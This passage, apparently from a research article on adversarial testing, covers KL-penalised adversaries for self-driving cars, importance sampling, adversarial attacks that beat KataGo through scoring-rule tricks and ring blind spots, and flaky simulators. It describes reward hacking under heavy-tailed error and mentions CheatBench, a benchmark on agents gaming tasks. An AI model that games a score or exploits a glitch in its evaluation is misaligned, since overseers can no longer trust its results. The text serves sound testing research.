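Hao and colleagues also put the prior first in the divergence, D(α₀ ‖ α), and the order matters. If an adversary walks into the stopped car (behaviour W) at one crossing in ten and otherwise behaves naturally, the divergence with the adversary first is 1.06, and it would rise to 2.44 if W were a million times rarer under the prior. With the prior first, it is 0.11 in both cases, because the sum gives almost no weight to actions people almost never take. That order mainly penalises an adversary for leaving out normal behaviour.

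SAGE lets the tester choose the balance between attack and realism after training. Its developers fine-tune two copies of a traffic model, one mostly for attack and one mostly for realism, then average the two networks' weights in whatever proportion the tester wants. The table of SAGE's results shows the trade-off, but its success rates were measured against a car that replayed a recorded drive without reacting. At full strength, SAGE succeeded in 76 per cent of scenarios against that car and 28 per cent against a car with a learned driving policy.

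### What the penalty buys at the crossing

The pedestrian crossing shows how a KL penalty affects an adversary's choice. Suppose the prior gives each behaviour its true frequency. Always hesitating (H) then has a divergence of 6.9 and a score of 0.40. Always running out from behind the van (R) has a divergence of 11.5 and a score of 0.95, and always walking into the stopped car (W) has a divergence of 13.8 and a score of 1.00. R has the highest score per unit of divergence, at 0.083, followed by W at 0.072 and H at 0.058.

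The mixture that maximises the penalised score gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its natural frequency times e^(score/β). For different prices this works out as follows:

| β | N: crosses normally | H: hesitates | R: runs out | W: walks into the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 82.8% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 78.5% | 21.3% |
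| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 45% | 55% |

The adversary hesitates (H) at no more than 6 per cent of crossings, whatever the value of β, although H reveals by far the most about the car. When the penalty for rarity is high, the adversary mostly crosses normally, and as the penalty falls, it moves on to failures that hardly any car could avoid. Penalising rarity therefore doesn't remove the need to check whether a failure was avoidable. If the score were regret, a β of 0.02 would produce H almost every time.

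A limit works better here than a penalty. Suppose the adversary may use no behaviour more than 1,000 times as often as people do. It can then walk into the car at 0.1 per cent of crossings at most and run out from behind the van at 1 per cent at most, so it hesitates at the remaining 98.9 per cent. But the tester has to choose the limit well. If it is 100,000, the adversary runs out from behind the van at 90 per cent of crossings and walks into the car at the other 10 per cent.

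### Rare jackpots and gaps in the prior

A KL penalty can fail completely if the score contains occasional enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for the training of language models, where developers often use the same penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, they treat the score as the goal plus an error and consider heavy tails. They define a tail as heavy if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

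Suppose, for illustration, that under the prior the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An adversary that raises this probability to 1/t adds about 1 or more to its average score, since it gains at least t once in every t episodes. For t = 100, it must make a one-in-a-million event happen once in a hundred episodes, at a divergence of 0.08. For t = 10,000, the divergence is 0.0017. As t grows, the adversary can therefore keep its gain while the penalty shrinks towards zero, and it can make the gain as large as it likes by raising the probability to a larger multiple of 1/t. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed error. If the goal itself has a light tail, policies with a vanishing penalty achieve no more of it than the prior does, however high their score.

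This could happen to a tester who rewards the adversary for impact force in a simulator that occasionally reports an absurdly high force. The adversary would drive normally nearly all the time and occasionally trigger the glitch. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, warns that such a policy is hard to recognise from its actions. A reader objected that rewards large enough to shape the training would stand out as outliers, which is a good reason for testers to look at the highest-scoring episodes individually before trusting an average.

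A score of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise has no tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent this kind of failure. But the crossing adversary had a bounded score and still ended up walking into a stopped car. Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimising the score advances the goal when the tails are light, the goal has no upper limit, and the error is independent of the goal. In the crossing, the goal has an upper limit and the error depends on the goal.

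Penalties on single actions can also miss a series of actions that would almost never happen. Suppose that at each step of a drive the prior drifts slightly left or right with equal probability, independently of earlier steps, while the adversary drifts right 90 per cent of the time. With the prior first, the divergence is 0.51 per step, so Hao and colleagues' formula would still give 98 per cent of the reward for natural driving. Over 50 steps, the adversary drifts right about 45 times, but the prior would do so at least that often in only two drives out of a billion. Another reader of the forum post points to a remedy from other researchers, which is to penalise the adversary for reaching unusual situations instead of choosing unusual actions.

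The prior is also a trained model, and it has gaps. Hao and colleagues left out clips that ended early because of a collision or because the car left the road, and the surrounding vehicles in their training clips followed fixed paths without reacting. The resulting model has little information about how people drive in the seconds before a crash, which is the kind of situation an adversary tries to create. Its predictions there are unreliable, and if it wrongly predicts a violent swerve, the adversary can swerve violently without penalty. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a prior trained without examples of distracted drivers will penalize distraction heavily, and the adversary will then avoid failures that happen on real roads every day.

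When SAGE's developers removed the map from its training, the model learned to take shortcuts across ground with no road. A weighted penalty for leaving the road helped, but ranking every path that obeyed the map above every path that didn't worked better. With this ranking, nearly 90 per cent of paths obeyed the map. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator that addresses the shortage of crashes more directly by using a prior that draws on real crashes.

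### Searching first and weighting afterwards

Instead of restricting the adversary, a tester can let it search and correct for frequency afterwards. Importance sampling is the statistical method for doing this. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight P(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ failureᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over n tests,

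where failureᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the adversary hesitates in half the tests. People hesitate at one crossing in a thousand, so each of these tests has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The car hits a hesitating pedestrian 40 per cent of the time, so hesitation contributes 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.0004 to the estimated collision rate. This matches its contribution in natural traffic, 0.001 × 0.40. Ordinary crossings contribute more, about 0.001, and the total for all four behaviours is 0.00141.

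The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, only if the test gives some probability to every scenario that can fail in natural traffic. If the other half of the tests were all ordinary crossings, R and W would never come up, and the estimate would be 0.7 per cent too low. This error is negligible here but could be serious for a car that fails only in rare situations.

Oversampling dangerous scenarios doesn't always make the estimate more precise, either. With hesitation in half the tests, a tester would need about 40 per cent more tests than with random crossings to reach the same precision, because most collisions come from ordinary crossings, which now make up only half the sample. The best share for hesitation is around 2 per cent, which would save roughly a quarter of the tests. An adversary trained to cause as many collisions as possible is therefore poorly suited to estimating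 how often they will happen. Oversampling saves far more tests when ordinary driving almost never ends in a crash.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied it to a car on a simulated stretch of Californian motorway with five other vehicles. They learned a range of human driving styles from recorded traffic and treated this as the natural distribution. Their search used the cross-entropy method, which repeats a simple loop:

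1. Draw scenarios from the current test distribution and run them.
2. Pick out the most dangerous, for example the worst 1 per cent.
3. Shift the distribution so that scenarios like these become more likely, using the weights P/q to account for natural frequency.

The search learned to box in the tested car and speed up the vehicles behind it. It produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. For one rare event, 100,000 tests gave an estimate of 20 per million with either method, but the standard error was 14 with random sampling and 9 with the learned distribution. However, the search also returned many sideswipes because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than frontal or rear collisions.

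Longer drives make the weights unstable. A drive's weight is the product of the ratios P/q for all its steps, and over 1,000 steps a ratio of 1.01 gives a weight of about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 gives 0.00004. A few drives with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by letting the surrounding vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time, which keeps the ratio at 1 for those steps. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one vehicle makes a hostile move.

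This network was difficult to train because so little of the driving was dangerous. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up those that remained, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In one comparison, this discarded 99.3 per cent of time steps. A standard algorithm learned to cause crashes from the remaining data but learned nothing useful from the full data.

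When the aim was to measure safety, the network was rewarded for making the weighted estimate less variable, not for crashes. The tested car crashed in 0.32 per cent of the resulting 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, compared with 0.000016 per cent in natural traffic, so the average recorded crash was given about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a natural one. The table gives the number of tests needed for an estimate accurate to within about 30 per cent.

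| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles. The counts leave out the simulated driving used to train the network, though the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining.

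In one variant of the method, the network collected its training data with its own changing policy instead of a fixed one. Crashes became more frequent during training, so a tester who watched only the number of crashes would have preferred this variant, but its weighted estimates came out below the true crash rate. Feng and colleagues attribute the underestimate to a mismatch between the reward and the precision of the estimate.

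The approach is now part of a proposed independent safety test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined weighted testing in simulated traffic with a second test that is closer to a driving exam. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they applied both to Autoware, an open-source driving program. From the weighted test, they estimated its crash rate at about 3 per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers. The same test also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then repaired.

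Liu and colleagues deliberately designed the exam without regard to how often each situation occurs in traffic. For cars cutting in, they extracted 11,701 examples from recorded traffic, graded the possible situations by how hard the tested car would have to brake, and drew more tests from the more dangerous ones. They excluded situations that demanded harder braking than they had observed in people. Autoware passed 6 of 14 such exams, and collided in 79 per cent of the cases where somebody crossed the road away from a crosswalk. A developer can act on that result without knowing how often people cross there.

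### How well anyone knows the frequencies

Feng and colleagues define an unbiased estimate as one with the same average as ordinary testing in simulated natural traffic. The weights therefore correct for the adversary's choices but not for errors in the traffic model. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly say that the failure probability is meaningful only if the natural distribution can be estimated.

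The frequency of rare behaviour is the hardest to estimate. In recordings of 100,000 crossings, a researcher would expect to see R once and might well not see it at all. Nine out of ten such collections would not include W. If a model is trained on these recordings, its estimates of how often R and W occur will depend on its assumptions, and any error in those estimates will also affect the weight of failures involving R or W.

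Comparing the simulation's total crash rate with official records is a useful but limited check. Liu and colleagues obtained 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was also similar. However, they fit the probabilities of human error in their model to crash data, which accounts for some of this agreement. The total can also be correct when its components are wrong. If the model had too many hesitating pedestrians and too few distracted ones, the errors could cancel out for human drivers but not for a car that handles distracted pedestrians well and hesitating ones badly.

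*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a measure that needs no frequencies. It calculates how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for the car, giving every scenario the same weight, whereas a crash rate weights each one by its probability. Errors in the traffic model therefore don't affect the result, but the measure treats W and N as equally important. The result also depends on how the tester describes the space. For example, measuring the gap between two cars in seconds instead of metres changes how much of the space is dangerous.

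How often a situation occurs can change once the tested agent is in use. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their traffic data, collected on roads with human drivers, contain no information about how people interact with self-driving cars. Pedestrians who learn that these cars nearly always stop may step out more casually. If ten times as many people hesitated in the road, the car in the crossing example would hit someone at 5 crossings per thousand instead of 1.4, with no change to its software. Hesitation would also replace ordinary crossing as the main source of collisions, so engineers should then make repairs in a different order.

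A large fleet can make a rare event routine even if the event is no more likely in any one encounter. If one pedestrian in a million walks into a stopped car, a company whose cars pass ten million pedestrians a day should expect about ten such collisions daily. These would probably be minor, and no change to the driving software would prevent them. But an equally rare failure at speed could cause serious harm, and a change to the software might prevent it.

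A malicious person who discovers that the car misjudges hesitation can hesitate at every crossing, however rarely ordinary pedestrians do so. The chance of a collision each time is then 0.40, and multiplying this by the frequency of hesitation among ordinary pedestrians would understate the danger a thousandfold. To judge the risk from such people, a tester needs the unweighted collision probability and some idea of how many would try and how difficult or risky it would be for them.

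## Winning by the scoring rule: two attacks on a Go program

Go avoids several difficulties of testing in traffic. The rules define the whole environment, every legal move is physically possible, and self-sabotage cannot occur because the game is zero-sum. But the scoring rule can still produce artefacts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and found two ways of beating it. One depends on how computers count points at the end of a game. The other captures a large group of stones that a beginner could have saved. Both attacks came from the same training method, so they are a good test of the checks that should separate informative failures from artefacts.

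### How a game of Go ends

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the kind of scoring used here, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point their stones surround. White, who moves second, gets a bonus of 6.5 points.

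Most games end with stones on the board that their owner could not save if play went on. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

Computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive, because a program that scores thousands of games cannot negotiate over which stones are dead. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. A few of the opponent's dead stones can therefore stop a whole region from counting for the player, unless the player captures them before the game ends.

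Suppose a game stops after 150 moves. Black has walled off a corner of 110 points. White controls the other 251 points, which hold 75 white stones and 25 scattered, hopeless black stones. The remaining 151 points there are empty and form one region that touches both colours.

| Scoring | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players agree that the 25 stones are dead | 257.5 | 110 | White wins by 147.5 |
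| Tromp-Taylor rules | 81.5 | 135 | Black wins by 53.5 |

White can also win under the Tromp-Taylor rules by capturing the 25 stones first, and loses only by passing too soon.

KataGo uses a slightly modified version of these rules. It removes dead stones from areas enclosed by "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every turn. White's walls in this example are not pass-alive, so the modification doesn't help.

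### Tricking KataGo into passing

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Its developers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, KataGo plays the network's first suggestion. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that KataGo is stronger than the best humans with about 128 visits or more per move.

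The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. When it looked ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The adversary's network started out random and would have lost almost every game, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an earlier version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half the time.

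The adversary takes one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo eventually passes, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins under the computer's scoring. Against KataGo without search, it won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent in every game and predicted an average win of about 134 points, although it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

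### Did the adversary beat KataGo or the rules?

Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, one player objected that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset".

Others pointed out that KataGo's territory in the sample game was sealed off, so any human would award it the win, and that every ruleset on their server includes a stage for removing dead stones. A version of KataGo that captured every dead stone before passing would also be tedious to play against. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, partly agrees, accepting that KataGo's confidence is "in a way" right because most of the scattered stones would be simple to capture.

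Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was not playing by human rules. It was trained on many rulesets, with the current one given to the network as an input, and the modified Tromp-Taylor rules came up at least as often as any other. The researchers set KataGo to use these rules and switched off the optional features that make it pass earlier against people. David Wu, KataGo's creator, independently confirmed the weakness. But the point about training is weaker than it sounds, because Wu estimated that this exact ruleset made up a few per cent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent with close variants.

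Giving KataGo time to look ahead provides better evidence. At 8 visits, the adversary still won 87.8 per cent of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. At 16 visits it won 8 per cent, and from 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. The search uses the same rules as the computer that scores the game, so it can find that a second pass would lose. If KataGo had been following human rules, looking further ahead would have given it no reason to play on. The early pass was therefore a mistake under the rules KataGo was using.

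The same result limits how much the mistake matters, because serious play uses far more than 32 visits. ELF OpenGo, another strong program, used 80,000 when it beat professionals. The abstract of the paper's first version, as quoted in the forum discussion, reported a win rate above 80 per cent against KataGo with 64 visits. When Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches, this attack no longer worked.

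Whether the passing attack found an artefact depends on what the tester wants KataGo to do. The attack found an artefact for someone who studies games under human scoring, but a fault that loses games for someone who enters KataGo in a computer tournament without search. Such faults can also matter outside research. A former moderator in the forum discussion recalled a cheat who provoked a bot into passing early and used the trick from several accounts. The moderator shut down the affected bots for a few days until their owner fixed them.

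### A patch and a second attack

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was completely secure. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. This confirms that passing caused the earlier losses. It does not show that the network had learned to judge the positions correctly, because the patch only removes the pass from the list of moves after the search has finished.

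The patch also created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever moves there first loses stones. The right choice is often to pass, which the patched program is not allowed to do. In one example, ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. One adversary learned to set up such positions consistently, but it lost to KataGo without the patch, so its wins were artefacts of the testers' own change.

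After the patch, another round of training produced the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo usually plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

The patch was not responsible for these losses, as games against the unpatched program showed:

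| KataGo's visits per move | Patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough because each comes from only 50 games. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games at a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo, much more than the first adversary needed.

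More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten losing positions from games against a less-trained version of the adversary, and KataGo found a winning move in eight of them when given 500,000 visits. They also took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo playing with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

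The counting rule matters much less here because the captured stones leave the board during play. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189 with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

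A tester can also change the scoring rule instead of the tested agent. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents game their tasks, includes Go positions in which an agent must beat KataGo within eight moves. Only a resignation by KataGo counts as a win, so ending the game with two passes does not count. This removes the incentive to trick KataGo into passing, but an agent that is far ahead after eight moves gets no credit if KataGo has not resigned.

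### Why a ring of stones causes the mistake

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. The score changed by at most one point and the best next moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer of the network. Later training against the cyclic attack changed the same channels.

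Wu suggested a cause in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an article about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between nearby points. It may therefore count a group's liberties by adding up partial totals along the chain of stones. If the chain forms a ring, these totals could keep going round, and the network would count the same liberties several times and judge the group safe. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this was broadly right.

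Wu also estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games, so training would do little to teach the network a better method. This rarity doesn't protect KataGo from an opponent who creates such a position on purpose.

### Other programs, a human expert and beginners

A failure that also occurs in other programs is less likely to come from a quirk of one program or its settings. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs were playing at a level that Wang and colleagues consider superhuman.

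These rates are stronger evidence of a shared fault than they look, because the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies and often got them wrong. It is also a very poor player otherwise. One of the researchers pointed out in the discussion of the article that somebody who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250. The adversary won its games with the cyclic attack, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

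A low transfer rate can mean that an attack is finely tuned to one opponent, even when other programs share the underlying fault. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged the positions. But agreement between programs is limited evidence, because programs built in similar ways could also share an artefact, such as the same mistake in counting the score.

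Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, provided stronger evidence by studying the adversary's games and then using the cyclic attack without computer help. On KGS, another Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available, an independently run version of KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits.

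Pelrine's wins show that the attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on access to the tested network. He won under ordinary playing conditions, and in the published examples the programs resigned, so nobody needed to count the points. His wins don't show that opponents would have discovered the attack by themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Pelrine is also an unusually strong amateur, so his wins don't show that weaker players could use the attack.

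Wang and colleagues also tested their adversaries against people. A member of the team who was new to Go beat both. The cyclic adversary then played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS and earned a beginner's rank. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and beginners beat the adversary, a relationship game theorists call non-transitive.

The circle rules out that the adversary had simply become a better Go player. A stronger player would also beat KataGo and raise its estimated exploitability, but without revealing any particular blind spot. The circle doesn't distinguish a serious fault from a technicality, however, because the passing adversary loses to beginners too. The adversaries were also at a slight disadvantage in the games against people, because they used KataGo's network to predict human replies.

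### Repairs that stop only the known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with threatened rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9 per cent of games against the new network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search.

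Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries they trained against each program.

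| Tested program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

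After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, given a little search, but it lost to new variations on the same idea. These variations look much alike to a person. Replaying a recorded attack after a repair can therefore give false reassurance, so testers need to search for new attacks. The training also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, because the version from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66 per cent of games.

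The transformer's losses count against part of Wu's explanation, because a different design should have avoided the problem if convolutional networks were the only cause. His other suggestion, that dangerous rings are too rare in training games, still fits the results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues describe a network that combines the two designs as more robust than a purely convolutional one on positions from the cyclic attack, but still vulnerable.

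In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back. It cannot, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. This is a real mistake rather than another loss on a technicality, although the rule makes it worse. KataGo had trained with that rule, its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids, and the gift would bring no benefit even if the rule didn't exist.

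Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for robustness that doesn't depend on the type of attack. Suppose a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program at moments chosen by an observer who knows everything about the game. If that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program is not "human-robust". None of the programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur can defend against each of the attacks almost every time.

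By this standard, the passing attack also exposes a failure under Tromp-Taylor rules, because a person who knows those rules would capture the scattered stones before passing. Under human scoring, the same person would pass as KataGo did, and win.

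## Whether a failure survives outside the simulator

A Go program plays by the same rules on any computer, but a driving simulator only imitates a road. Some simulated collisions could never happen on a real road, and others depend on chance events in the software.

### How a simulator produces failures of its own

Simulators move the world forward in steps. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, takes 20 steps a second by default, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 0.7 metres in each. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran CARLA with steps of 0.15 seconds, in which the same car travels 2.1 metres. In one of its tests, the car failed if it was still moving within a metre of a pedestrian, so braking one step later could change the result.

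Coarse steps can also make collisions unrealistic. Two cars can be slightly apart at one step and overlap at the next, and the simulator must then push them apart. If the overlap is deep, the force may throw one car across the road. The outcome also depends on how the simulator represents a car. Of the three simulators in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, BeamNG models cars as soft bodies that can bend, while Udacity and Donkey model them as rigid bodies.

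Simulated sensors can hide failures as well as create them. The simple simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used give the driving program the exact position of every obstacle, so a fault in recognising pedestrians cannot show up. But if a simulated laser scanner returns fewer points than a real one, the car may miss a pedestrian it would have detected on a real road.

Many simulated road users follow a script. If the tested car slows down for a good reason, a scripted van behind it keeps going and hits it, whereas most drivers would have braked.

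Simulators don't always produce the same result twice, either. In theory, two runs with the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator, are identical. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the reasons they can differ. With concurrency, several parts of the program run at once and may finish in a different order each time. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, add rounding errors and known bugs, including one in how a recent version of CARLA detects collisions.

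### Why a search finds these errors

Suppose a simulator error turns one scenario in a thousand into a crash, and the tested car otherwise never crashes. A tester who draws 1,000 scenarios at random should see about one crash. A genetic algorithm keeps the worst-scoring scenarios and makes altered copies of them, so it starts copying the crash scenario as soon as it appears. If the copies also trigger the error and their number doubles in each generation, they fill a population of 20 within five generations, or about 100 tests. Reinforcement learning comes to concentrate on such crashes in a similar way.

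Selecting the worst result from repeated runs can inflate the number of failures even when the scenarios are random. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random scenarios for Pylot, a driving program built from several neural networks, and ran them in CARLA. When they ran each of 1,000 scenarios once, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19. When they ran each one ten times and kept the worst result, the number rose to 66. With BeamNG and its built-in driving program, the number of scenarios in which the car strayed from its lane rose from 240 to 669. Any search that keeps only the worst result it has found makes the same kind of selection.

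Sorokin and colleagues ran the same genetic search in simple and detailed simulators, then replayed the simple simulators' failures in the detailed ones. In a scenario where another car cuts in, the search in the simple simulator ran an average of 613 tests and found no failure that recurred in CARLA, one of the detailed simulators. The search in CARLA ran about half as many tests and found 129 failures. It is unclear how much of this difference arose because false failures misdirected the search, since the simple simulator may also have been unable to produce the real ones.

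### Replaying a failure, from the cheapest check to the dearest

A tester can replay the adversary's recorded moves or run the trained adversary again. The recorded moves are the same every time, but a small change in the tested car's timing can make them miss. The trained adversary can adjust to that change, though it may then cause a different failure. Recorded moves are therefore better for checking one particular failure, while running the adversary is better for checking whether the weakness persists.

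| Replay with | If the failure recurs | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | It was not a single unlucky run, but a constant simulator error would recur too | It depends on chance, and may still be a real, intermittent fault |
| Slightly different positions, speeds and timing | It doesn't need an exact coincidence | It happens only in a narrow range of conditions |
| A second simulator | An error found only in the first simulator is not the cause | At least one simulator is wrong, or the two posed different problems |
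| Road users who react | Ordinary reactions don't prevent it | The script caused it, or somebody made up for the tested car's mistake |
| A real car on a test track | It can happen with real sensors and brakes | The simulation was wrong, or the track failed to recreate the scenario |

Rerunning a scenario with a new seed takes only computing time, and it often changes the result. Amini and colleagues ran each scenario ten times in five combinations of simulator, driving program and type of test. For the safety requirement most affected in each combination, the verdict changed between runs in 1 to 74 per cent of scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of violations varied in 96 of them. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, it varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, although the driving program and the scenarios were also different.

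In CARLA, repeated runs of 217 of the 220 scenarios had diverged by the third set of sensor readings, and these small differences then grew. In one motorway scenario, a car on the right sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs, that car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the tested car recovered from a milder impact.

Some intermittent failures are worth keeping. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 inconsistent scenarios and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets vanished beneath the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning round. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences that sometimes determined whether the car hit something.

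Ten reruns without a crash are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a car that crashes in a quarter of runs has a 6 per cent chance of getting through all ten. A tester should therefore report how often the failure recurs instead of a single verdict.

The next check changes the scenario slightly, such as by moving the pedestrian's starting point a few centimetres or delaying her by a tenth of a second. This matters because a failure may not recur. In one of the inconsistent MetaDrive scenarios, the tested car sometimes stayed in the middle lane and finished without a violation, and sometimes drifted right and struck the pavement. A failure that still occurs after small changes covers a range of situations, so people are more likely to encounter it. One that disappears may still expose a fault, but it is harder to reproduce on a track, where nobody can control timing to the millisecond.

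### What a second simulator adds

A second simulator takes more work, because engineers have to rebuild the scenario in it and connect the driving program. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios once in a simple simulator and once in a detailed one, using two driving programs. Depending on the program, the two simulators gave the same result in 62 or 79 per cent of scenarios, and that result was nearly always no failure. Both recorded a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, or about ten. Between 6.5 and 25.4 per cent of the failures recorded in one simulator recurred in the other, depending on the program and on which simulator's failures are counted. The paper is inconsistent about which simulator missed more of the other's failures.

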